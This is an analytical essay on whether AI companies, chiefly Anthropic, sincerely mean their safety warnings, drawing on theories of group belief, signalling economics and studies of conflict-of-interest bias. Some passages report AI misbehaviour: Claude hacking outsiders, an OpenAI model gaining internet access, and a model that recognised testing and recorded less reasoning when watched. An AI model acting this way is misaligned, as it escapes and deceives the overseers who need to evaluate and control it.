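- It treats every claim alike, so that the group's verdict on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and in the same way each time.
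- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of views, including whatever follows from them.

The managers' table shows why, at least for a group of three. Two managers accept that the model will behave well, two accept that the safeguards will work, and two accept that the model is *not* safe to release. A procedure that gives people equal weight and treats claims alike must therefore accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, the company contradicts itself. If it rejects them, then because the company has to take one side or the other, it must hold that the model *is* safe while denying both things that would make it safe.

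Real groups have to give something up. They can vote on the premises and accept whatever conclusion follows, or they can insist on unanimity, which often leaves them with no view at all. List and Pettit thought that many corporations implicitly leave it to their directors to keep the company's views consistent.

Pettit concluded that a group which keeps its judgements consistent has a mind of its own, because you can't work out what it thinks by counting its members' opinions. Its past judgements also constrain it. He imagined a political party that announces in March that it will not raise taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it can't simply take a fresh vote on increasing other spending, because inconsistent policies would make it a laughing-stock. Similarly, if an AI company publishes a rule that models with a certain dangerous ability need stronger security,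 and later reports that its new model has that ability, it is committed to the stronger security even if most of its managers would now vote against it.

Pettit's later paper *Five elements of group agency* (2023) argues that an authorised spokesperson's words settle what a group thinks, rather than report what it already thinks, because the members have agreed to let those words guide them. The group therefore can't excuse itself later by saying that it was wrong about its own mind. It can say that it changed its mind, unless it has pledged an intention, which rules out that excuse too. Pettit does not think a group can pledge a belief, because beliefs have to follow evidence that the group does not control. Anthropic could promise to fund interpretability research until 2035, for example, but it could not promise to go on thinking that interpretability is crucial.

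### The tobacco board

If a company can acquire a belief by adopting an official position, it can easily make its claims sincere. Lackey illustrated this with a slightly fictionalised version of the tobacco company Philip Morris. In the example, every board member believes that smoking is highly addictive and linked to lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they openly agree that the company's official position will be that smoking is neither highly addictive nor bad for people's health. The company then publishes this position in its advertising.

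On Gilbert's account, the board has done everything necessary for Philip Morris to believe that smoking is safe. Its advertisements would be sincere, and the company would be mistaken but not lying. Lackey considered this a decisive objection to the account, and it is hard to disagree. Williams observed that people cannot simply decide to believe something, so if a board can do so for profit, the result isn't much like a belief.

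Lackey's own account of group belief has two conditions, given in full in Dunn's review of her book *The Epistemology of Groups*. A significant percentage of the group's "operative members", roughly those with a say in its decisions, must believe the claim, and their combined reasons must not be substantively incoherent. If half of an executive team thought a model was safe because it wasn't capable enough to do harm, and the other half thought it was safe because it was capable enough to recognise and refuse harmful requests, they would all vote to release it. But on Lackey's account, the company would probably not believe that the model was safe.

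She treated speech differently from belief, because people can authorise somebody else to speak for them but not to believe for them. A company can therefore assert something that none of its members believes. Its words can come from its spokespeople while its beliefs come from its decision-makers, and the company is insincere when its words do not match its beliefs.

Dunn accepted Lackey's objection to Gilbert's account, but denied that it refutes every view on which groups have minds of their own. Suppose the company's charter makes the three managers vote on each premise, and that the company adopted this rule because it sincerely thought it was the most reliable method. The company then believes that the model is safe to release, although two of the three managers disagree. Nobody chose this belief because it was profitable. The managers voted honestly, and they could not change the rule.

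Lackey worried that a group could keep changing its rule until it got the belief it wanted. Dunn answered that nothing in the theory allows this. This is a good defence of the theory but less reassuring about AI developers, which generally write their own release policies and can amend them. Lackey's suspicion is reasonable if a developer relaxes a rule shortly before a new model would have failed it.

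### What Coxon and Hubinger said

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In his resignation post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He said that many executives and senior researchers in fact softened their language for the press and expressed fear in private. He added that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to build it themselves because no one else would act responsibly.

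Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was right about what people there believed. He was one of two current employees who publicly confirmed some of Coxon's claims, according to Fortune (2026).

Coxon thought Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, but he had found its safety efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. He had stopped believing that any company could responsibly develop AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his equity would have vested, so he had little to gain from promoting Anthropic.

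This is good evidence that some people at Anthropic believe its gravest warnings. It is weaker evidence about most of the staff, whose beliefs would matter on the summative view. People can also agree that AI "could kill us all" while disagreeing about how likely that is. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. A colleague who put it at one in ten thousand could sincerely say "could" too, but would have much less reason to slow down. Pettit thought that groups hold yes-or-no judgements, not the degrees of belief that individuals hold. A company whose staff disagree this widely therefore has to agree on an official figure or settle for a word such as "low".

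Anthropic calls the risk from its current models "low", and Hubinger agreed. He was worried about superintelligence that might arise once AI systems improve themselves, and he said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning it. On Gilbert's account, the company's belief about that danger is the position its members have settled on. On Lackey's account, it depends on what the decision-makers really think. If Coxon is right that some of them are more frightened than they admit, their companies' warnings may be insincere because they are too mild, whereas critics usually suspect that such warnings are exaggerated. But Coxon was describing the industry in general, and Amodei's public talk of "real danger" is not mild.

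Hubinger's wording moves between personal and corporate belief. He wrote "we really do earnestly believe" that AI could kill everyone, where "we" might mean the company or just many of the people in it. When he gave a number, he switched to "I personally think". He then returned to "we" to say there was no plan, and there he must have meant the company. On both Lackey's and Pettit's accounts, a speaker needs authority to speak for the group, so a researcher's post on X would not normally count as a statement by the company. But Hubinger is well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan, so his post is useful evidence of what the company believes, even if the company did not say it.

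### Essays, lobbyists and lawyers

Amodei's essays are harder to classify than Hubinger's post. He signs them personally, but a chief executive is a company's most obvious spokesperson, and the 2025 essay announced what Anthropic was doing and aimed to achieve. He could not easily claim those parts were only his private opinions.

Lobbyists and lawyers are in almost the opposite position to safety researchers, because they have authority to speak for the company but usually little say in its decisions about models. If a chief executive warns of catastrophe while a lobbyist tells legislators that the danger is too remote to regulate, the company has asserted both. Pettit would expect it to withdraw one of the claims or lose its credibility. On Lackey's account, the lobbyist's claim is insincere if the decision-makers disbelieve it, even if the lobbyist believes it. Courtroom argument is a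 partial exception, because everybody knows a lawyer is there to make the best case. Investors read a share prospectus as the company's own account of its risks, whoever drafted it, so the exception doesn't apply there.

In Hyska's example, a reporter asks a drug company's spokesperson whether an opioid pill is still safe if someone crushes it. She doesn't know, guesses that the company thinks so, and says yes. The board members know from confidential tests that crushing the pill is dangerous, but they don't learn of her answer until later. On Lackey's account, the company has said something it does not believe. But it may not have lied, because lying also requires an intention to deceive, and on several leading theories of group intention the company had none. Hyska then supposes that an executive kept the spokesperson uninformed so that the company could make the false claim without lying.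 An AI company could do the same by withholding worrying test results from the people who write its announcements.

Even the decision-makers may not know what their company believes. Each might privately think a model is dangerous but assume the others think it is safe. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Hyska argues that, on Lackey's account, the company could then believe the model is dangerous while also believing that it believes the model is safe.

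Perhaps no single account is right for every purpose, as the title of *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) suggests. Lackey's account is the most useful for judging sincerity because it separates a company's beliefs from its announcements. Whose beliefs count then depends on the claim. If a company says that a model is safe, the beliefs that count are those of the people who decide whether to release it and the people who interpret the tests for them. If it promises to fund interpretability research, the beliefs that count are those of the people who control the budget, however enthusiastic the researchers may be.

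### When the believers leave

Pettit held that a group's attitudes should persist when its personnel change. If Amodei and the other founders left Anthropic, the company could still believe that interpretability is crucial, as long as its procedures and official positions stayed the same. On Gilbert's account, too, newcomers could adopt the existing view until they agreed on another. On Lackey's account, the company might lose the belief when the founders left, since their successors might see interpretability as merely a respectable field. In that case, if Anthropic kept handing out its information sheet about "a fundamental problem for AI safety", the once-sincere wording would be insincere, though the company's promises would still bind it.

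New shareholders would probably change a company's beliefs slowly. Most of them have no part in deciding whether a model is safe, so their opinions hardly count. But they can revolt against the directors, who choose the executives, who in turn choose the people in charge of safety. A company that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic has filed to do, could stop believing its own warnings without anyone deciding that it should.

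Resignations can have a similar effect. Reporter.gr notes that Coxon was one of the first people to leave Anthropic over safety, although a safety researcher had left earlier in 2026 to pursue poetry, warning that the world was in danger. If the employees most afraid of AI keep leaving because of that fear, the company's warnings will increasingly come from people who believe them less.

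## Do a developer's actions show that it means what it says?

Jacob Coxon's warnings were easier to believe because he gave up equity by resigning when he did. A company can also make its claims easier to believe by doing something expensive, and Anthropic says it has done so many times. Its critics point to other actions that look more like those of a company trying to win a race.

### Cheap talk

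Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. The standard analysis is Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which one party has information and sends a message to another, who then decides what to do. They showed that the listener can learn more when the two parties' interests are closer.

To illustrate their model with invented figures, suppose the danger from a new AI system could be anywhere between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. The government wants regulation as strict as the danger warrants. The company knows the danger and wants regulation to be looser than that by 0.1. The government can't trust an exact number from the company, because the company would understate the danger. If the government corrected for this, the company would understate it further.

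A vaguer message can still be honest. Suppose the company says "low" when the danger is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above. The government sets strictness at the average of each range, 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". If the danger is exactly 0.7, the company would like a strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses. If the danger is lower, it prefers the response to "low", and if the danger is higher, the response to "high", so it never gains by lying. But if the company wants regulation to be looser than the government does by 0.25 or more, the government learns nothing even from a vague message. A word like "low", which Anthropic uses for the risk from its current models, may be about as much as an interested party can credibly say.

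A developer can face consequences for some false safety claims. It can be sued over a false statement in a share prospectus, and employees who know better may talk to journalists. But Anthropic risks almost nothing by saying that interpretability is crucial.

### Costly signals

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explained how people can make themselves believed when anyone could make the same claim. In a simple version, able workers produce 2 units of value and other workers produce 1, but employers cannot tell them apart. A year of education costs able workers 0.5 but costs the others 1 because they find it harder. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. Able workers will get the education because it costs them 0.75 and raises their pay by 1, while the others won't because it would cost them 1.5. Employers can therefore rely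 on education as a sign of ability, even if the workers learned nothing useful.

A costly signal is an act that shows a belief or intention because it would cost too much for someone who lacked it. Spending a billion dollars on safeguards is better evidence that a company cares about safety than publicly burning the same amount. Burning the money would cost the company just as much whether it cared or not, so the size of the expense isn't enough to show sincerity. If the company buys safeguards, it gets something it wants in return if it is sincere, but only publicity if it is cynical.

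Few acts completely separate sincere companies from cynical ones, but an act can still be evidence of sincerity. Suppose there are 100 sincere companies and 100 cynical ones, and that 60 of the sincere companies and 20 of the cynical ones would take an expensive safety measure. If a company takes the measure, the probability that it is sincere rises from 50% to 75% (60 of 80). If it doesn't, the probability falls to one in three (40 of 120).

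The calculation can be repeated for further acts only if the acts are independent, so that a cynical company that has done the first is still only 20% likely to do the second. In that case, a second act of the same kind would raise the probability to 90% and a third to about 96%. But a single motive can easily produce several acts. A cynical company that wanted to look responsible before selling its shares might start a research institute, call for a slowdown and delay a model, all in the same year. If cynical companies that do the first act are as likely as sincere ones to do the second, the second adds no evidence and the probability stays at 75%.

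According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic called for an industry-wide slowdown while it was hurrying towards a stock market listing, and outside observers linked the two.

### Two lists

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and listed nine of its recent actions that fit poorly with what it had said. Amodei replied at length. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced and discussed the exchange in his newsletter, thezvi.

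| Calvin's items | Amodei's response |
|---|---|
| A team to design Anthropic's own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | These are ordinary business, and they came before he called for a slower pace |
| Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing risk as its models improve; a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside it | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
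| A letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders; the comment "you can't do safety from second place"; a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law | Anthropic could have handled these better |

Amodei then gave his own list of things Anthropic had done in the past year that helped safety and hurt its business. It had supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety, when regulation was unpopular. It had put strict biological safeguards on its models and held back its Mythos models for months. Amodei had called for giving the government the power to block releases, and the company had supported export controls on chips and refused to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. He also mentioned Anthropic's long public reports on risk and "the events of February 2026", when the company clashed with the US Department of War. He thought his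 list far outweighed Calvin's.

Both men chose their items to make a case, so neither list is a reliable sample of what Anthropic does. Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each of his decisions. Mowshowitz didn't think any of them was a nefarious scheme, but he thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

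### Looking for other motives

Amodei's most persuasive example is Anthropic's biological safeguards. The filters refuse so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. This extra strictness is hard to explain as a cynical attempt to avoid blame for a biological weapon, because competitors have the same reason to fear blame and chose looser filters. It also loses Anthropic customers every day and brings little publicity.

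The delay to Mythos is more ambiguous. Anthropic had the models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against hackers. In the meantime it offered them to selected partners for defending computer systems. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead as a result. A company that cared only about money might also hesitate to release a powerful hacking tool, since one disaster could ruin the company, and giving important customers early access is good for business. Still, four months is a long wait in this industry, and Amodei's explanation fits what Anthropic did with the models in that time.

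He told a similar story about the first Claude at the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that Anthropic delayed its release by about six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, partly because it did not want to start a race. In hindsight, Anthropic gave up a great deal by waiting. But nobody knew then how popular ChatGPT would be, and the delay is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that the company expected to lose something by it.

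Calls for regulation are weaker evidence. In June, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* replied that heavy regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture. Large companies can afford to comply with rules that may be too expensive for small ones.

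If that were Amodei's aim, he would have a good reason to support a ban on open-weight models, which people can use without paying Anthropic. He says he doesn't support one. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he admitted a ban would shield American companies like his from competition, but said this had "never been my goal". He also called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His decision not to back a rule that would have helped him is some evidence in his favour, though he does want tougher controls on the most powerful systems, including open ones.

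Calvin's items also need testing, because a sincere company might have done some of them. The $500 billion of computing power is the largest number on either list, but it is almost no evidence either way, because a cynical company would buy the computing power to make money and a sincere one would buy it if it thought it had to stay at the frontier.

The letter to Congress is more damaging. Anthropic wrote that the hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked this back. Its staff may have believed the milder explanation at first. But Anthropic warns the public about misaligned AI, and when it had an unusually good example, it told the people who could regulate it that the problem was a mistake in the set-up.

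The draft bill supports the same conclusion, since it would have protected Anthropic from stricter state laws. A month later, Amodei took a different position, writing in an essay that any federal bill should mainly set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas. He might have believed this all along, the criticism might have changed his mind, or it might have shown him that the old position was too damaging to keep.

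### Six per cent

How a developer uses its resources is harder to fake than what it writes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* publishes a few figures on how the company uses its computing power. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety. The share was about 12% within the part of that research that AI was driving.

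The 6% looks small for a company whose chief executive called interpretability "arguably more important" than the stream of new models, especially as it covers all safety work, not just interpretability. Anthropic says the estimate is conservative. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reports that the company counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. Some safety research also depends more on people than on computers.

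Safety research can be important to a developer even if it uses few resources, just as a family might consider its smoke alarm more important than its sofa and still spend far more on the sofa. It would be more useful to know whether Anthropic's safety researchers go without computing power that they could use well, but we can't learn that from one week's percentage. A series of figures would help, particularly if the share rose or fell when computing power was scarce.

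Outsiders would also need to trust the classification. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job their chips run, including who ran it and what it was for, and then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. They argue that a basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong incentives to exploit its loopholes. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures, even under heavy pressure.

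Publishing the figure counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, because a company that only wanted to impress people could have withheld it or counted the ambiguous work as safety.

### Six weeks, or two to three days

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. He called it "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if safety had not improved enough by January.

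UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company had also already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and related teams, and that more than 100 others were following. Smaller-scale research is continuing, which Amodei said would make up for some of the lost time but by no means all of it.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If they are right, the delay does very little for the public, but that doesn't make it insincere. Only the size of Anthropic's sacrifice bears on whether it meant the delay, because a company could give up a lot and still achieve nothing.

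The sacrifice may not have hurt Anthropic, though. It had been a public company for eleven days, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. If investors reward a company for delaying, a cynical company will delay too. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, partly defends Anthropic by noting that a major index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. Nobody can therefore say how much of the rise was due to Amodei's essay.

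The same post objects, more convincingly, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Its author still believes that the company moved something. In October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in its share prospectus, where lying would have been legally dangerous. The prospectus is therefore better evidence of the delay than the essay, though the essay got the press attention. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures might slow it down relative to its competitors, which suggests that it expected the delay to hurt the company.

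### The promise to stop

Anthropic made a stronger commitment in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, which said the company would pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Version 3, in February 2026, dropped this unilateral commitment and introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmaps, whose goals Anthropic sets and grades for itself. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explaining to Time magazine that the company no longer thought unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

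Kaplan reasonably argues that if one careful company stops and several careless ones carry on, the world may be no safer. But competitors were an obvious possibility in 2023, and a promise to stop is only useful if the company keeps it when stopping is expensive. According to the blog, Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it removed it. The blog's author doesn't claim that the money caused the change, and the dates can't show that it did.

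Anthropic may well have been sincere when it made the 2023 promise, despite the later change. The change casts much more doubt on its future commitments than on its past sincerity. People will reasonably wonder whether Anthropic will keep its next unilateral commitment the first time it matters.

Anthropic unilaterally delayed a model nine months after deciding that it should not bind itself to stop alone. These decisions are consistent, because a company can reject a binding rule and still choose to wait when it thinks waiting is wise. But outsiders now have to rely on Anthropic's judgement in each case, whereas before they had a rule to hold it to.

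### Pledges and pauses at other companies

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024, after OpenAI had broken up the team, that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

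The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's computing power later grew tenfold, the same amount would be only 2% of the new total. Comparing the 20% with Anthropic's 6% doesn't show that OpenAI cared more, because the 20% is a promised share of a fixed stock, while the 6% is a measurement of research use in one week.

More recently, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This is better evidence than the pledge because OpenAI really did stop, and it gave up training time immediately. But such an escape would worry any company, even one that cared only about its reputation and trade secrets.

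A company's actions after a pause also matter. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes OpenAI pausing its biggest training run for a few weeks because its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. Safety testers then found that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

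Scoring many companies on the same promises is a more systematic way to compare words with actions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments that AI companies made to the US government starting in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They searched for public evidence from 16 companies up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, Anthropic was second with 80.0%, and the average was 53%.

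These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company got no credit for anything it did privately, even though the commitments mostly did not require it to publish. Conversely, some companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images even though they did not make any. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. This reporting fulfilled a commitment to the White House, but companies would have promoted their products without making that commitment.

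They recommended that companies report what they did differently because of the commitments. That is also the right question to ask about sincerity. OpenAI got its point for advancing safety research even though, during the period covered, it broke up the team to which it had promised the 20%.

### "If they believed it, they would stop"

Many people think all this detail is irrelevant. They argue that Anthropic's leaders can't really believe AI might kill everyone, because they would have stopped building it if they did.

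The argument holds only if stopping would make people safer, or at least if Anthropic thinks it would. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Anthropic's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if they drop out and 18% if they stay. They could be terrified and still carry on. If they thought the chance was 22% if they stayed, they couldn't defend continuing on grounds of safety. A warning shows only that they think both numbers are high. Whether they should stop depends on which is lower, and Anthropic has an enormous financial interest in concluding that staying is safer.

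Sincere people can also fail to act on their beliefs. Plenty of smokers believe smoking will kill them. A company under pressure from investors and competitors could believe its warnings but lack the resolve to follow them. That would be a serious fault, but a different one from insincerity.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic's presence reduces the danger through a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push other companies to copy it. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. He admits that being ahead also speeds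 up the whole field, but argues that the leading company can put more pressure on the others to improve.

There is some evidence for this. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's scaling policy, but Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that large companies facing similar regulatory pressure might have developed these in parallel. He concludes that the claim is harder to falsify than it looks.

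The main trouble with this argument is that if Anthropic has to be at the frontier to do good, then almost anything that keeps it there is good for safety. Anthropic could use this argument to justify the chips, the $500 billion of computing power and the use of Claude to speed up research. It could even justify dropping the promise to stop, although Anthropic was supposed to raise its competitors' standards and instead abandoned one of its own because of what they were doing. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's safety framework has a similar escape clause, under which it might relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

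Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz highlighted this in thezvi because it means that Anthropic could slow down without giving up its strategy. The concession is also hard to reconcile with "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz's more fundamental objection is that the strategy encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and he thinks that even the best current practices are woefully inadequate.

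The strategy would be easier to take seriously if Anthropic said in advance what evidence would count against the strategy. It could name the practices it expects others to copy, with dates, and say how large a lead it needs. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz could find no explanation of how the company would discover this. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic at least tried to describe the conditions for stopping.

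### What can outsiders conclude?

Anthropic's actions suggest that it probably believes its warnings about misuse. The best evidence is its biological filters, because the company pays for them continually and its competitors chose differently. The long wait before releasing Mythos is also evidence. The record is more mixed on the dangers of misaligned AI, where a delay that appears costly suggests the company is sincere but the letter to Congress counts against it.

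Anthropic's actions reveal much less about whether it really thinks interpretability is crucial. None of the things Amodei cited as sacrifices is mainly about interpretability. This may be because the research is fairly cheap and Amodei expects it to bring a commercial advantage. A cynical company might fund it for the same reasons. The strongest evidence of sincerity is that Anthropic publishes its methods, which lets competitors use them, though publication also attracts researchers and good press. Anthropic also stopped mentioning its 2027 goal without explanation, which a company might do whether or not it had meant it.

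Even a perfect record of sacrifice would not rule out the possibility that a company's sincerity makes it more aggressive. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. On this view, the people at Anthropic make real sacrifices, conclude that they can be trusted with powerful AI, and then do whatever keeps them ahead. We would expect both Amodei's list and Calvin's from such a company. Calvin's items would then be consequences of its sincerity, and no amount of sacrifice would make them less worrying.

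## Is a sincere safety claim more likely to be true?

If outsiders could prove that Anthropic means everything it publishes, they would still need to know how often its beliefs are right. A small calculation with invented figures shows how much that accuracy matters.

Suppose an informed outsider gives a safety claim a 30% chance of being true before hearing from the developer. Out of 100 claims like it, 30 are true and 70 are false. A cynical developer makes all 100 because they are all good for business, so hearing the developer make one of them leaves the outsider's estimate at 30%.

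A sincere developer makes only the claims it believes. Suppose it considers 30 true claims and 70 false ones, and would believe 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. It then makes 27 true claims and 7 false ones, so each claim it makes has a 79% chance of being true (27 in 34).

Now suppose wishful thinking leads the developer to believe half of the false claims. It is just as sincere as before and still makes 27 true claims, but it also makes 35 false ones, so the chance that a claim it makes is true falls to 27 in 62, or 44%.

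In general, if the developer believes a true claim with probability a and a false one with probability b, the chance that a claim it makes is true is

0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b)

Sincerity lets the listener treat what the developer says as what it believes. After that, only a and b matter. If they are equal, a sincere developer's word is worth no more than the cynic's. (Real cynics are a little more informative than this one, because they avoid claims that somebody could easily disprove.)

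Wishful thinking makes unwelcome claims more credible. Suppose a developer is so reluctant to believe bad news that it accepts only 15 of 30 true reports of a fault and 1 of 70 false ones. When it announces a fault, there is a 94% chance (15 in 16) that the fault is real. Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team and presumably wishes interpretability would reliably catch deceptive AI, which is a reason to take him seriously when he argues that it won't. The people who built the field at Anthropic would probably think interpretability was crucial even if it wasn't, so their belief that it is crucial is weaker evidence.

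Warnings of catastrophe are harder to classify because they are obviously unwelcome but also signal to customers and investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

### Honest people with something to gain

Nobody has measured a and b for an AI company, but psychologists and economists have studied how interests affect honest people's beliefs. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews some of the best experiments. Pairs of students read the same evidence from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They bargained over a settlement for real money, paying legal costs for every delay. If they failed to agree, the driver paid the motorcyclist the amount a real judge had awarded after reading the same evidence.

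Before bargaining, each student privately predicted the judge's award, with a bonus for accuracy, and wrote down what they thought would be fair. The other side never saw these answers, so no one could gain by exaggerating. Yet on average the motorcyclists predicted an award about $14,500 higher than the drivers did, and their idea of a fair settlement was about $17,700 higher.

In a later experiment, some pairs learned their roles before reading the evidence and others only afterwards. The gap between their predictions was about $18,600 in the first group and $6,900 in the second, and the share of pairs who failed to settle was 28% in the first and 6% in the second. Most of the bias therefore seems to have entered while the students were reading, because knowing which side they wanted to win changed how they saw the evidence.

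Telling students about the bias did not help, because they expected it to affect their opponents. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case did help. Only 4% of pairs who made a list failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs who did not. An AI company could copy this by making the team that wants to release a model write down the best reasons to think it is dangerous.

In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman gave participants the same information about a company for sale. Each participant played the buyer, the seller, or an auditor who worked for one of them but was supposed to be impartial. The auditors gave a public valuation, then a private one that earned them more money the more accurate it was. Their private valuations were still biased, which suggests that the auditors believed the figures and weren't merely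 pleasing their clients.

Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described an experiment of this design in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). The private estimates of the sellers' auditors averaged 30% higher than those of the buyers' auditors. They also reported a test in which 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. The auditors were 30% more likely to approve the accounts if they imagined that the audited company had hired them than if they imagined that an outside investor had.

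These experiments used small payments or imaginary clients, while real auditors can lose their careers over a bad judgement. But the participants had held their roles for less than an afternoon. An AI executive may have held theirs for years, with a fortune in shares depending on it.

In medicine, the Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) collected 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Too few papers compared results on harms to determine whether those differed.

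Sloppy methods don't explain the gap. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received the treatment). The remaining explanations include comparing a drug with a weak alternative, choosing which results to emphasise, and leaving bad studies unpublished.

The review can't show how many of these researchers were sincere. Companies may also sponsor trials of the products most likely to work, which would explain some of the difference without bias. But regulators can demand drug companies' data, and the companies have to register many trials in advance. AI developers mostly choose their own tests, decide when to stop testing and write up the results themselves, so there is little reason to expect their interests to affect their findings less than drug companies' interests do.

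### Are believers good judges?

Unlike the students in the bargaining experiments, who did not choose their roles, many people at Anthropic chose the company because they trusted its mission. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a recruit from a large charitable funder explains such a move and thanks former colleagues for showing what "ethical and epistemic sincerity can make possible". Someone who changes jobs for reasons like these has more than a salary at stake, because if the company turned out to be making the world more dangerous, they would have to accept that they had helped.

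Recruitment also makes agreement among the staff weaker evidence that a safety claim is true. If half of all qualified researchers think Anthropic's approach to safety will work, and only that half applies, almost everyone at Anthropic will think so whether or not they are right. The agreement of a thousand employees selected this way is only slightly stronger evidence than the opinion of one.

Employees' motives can affect their judgment in different ways, though. Those who joined because they were afraid of AI may notice a danger sooner than those who came for the money. Jacob Coxon gave up equity because he no longer thought any company could handle the danger alone.

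Developers also know far more about their own models than outsiders do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR reported on three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Anyone judging Anthropic's progress by its public models would have been months out of date.

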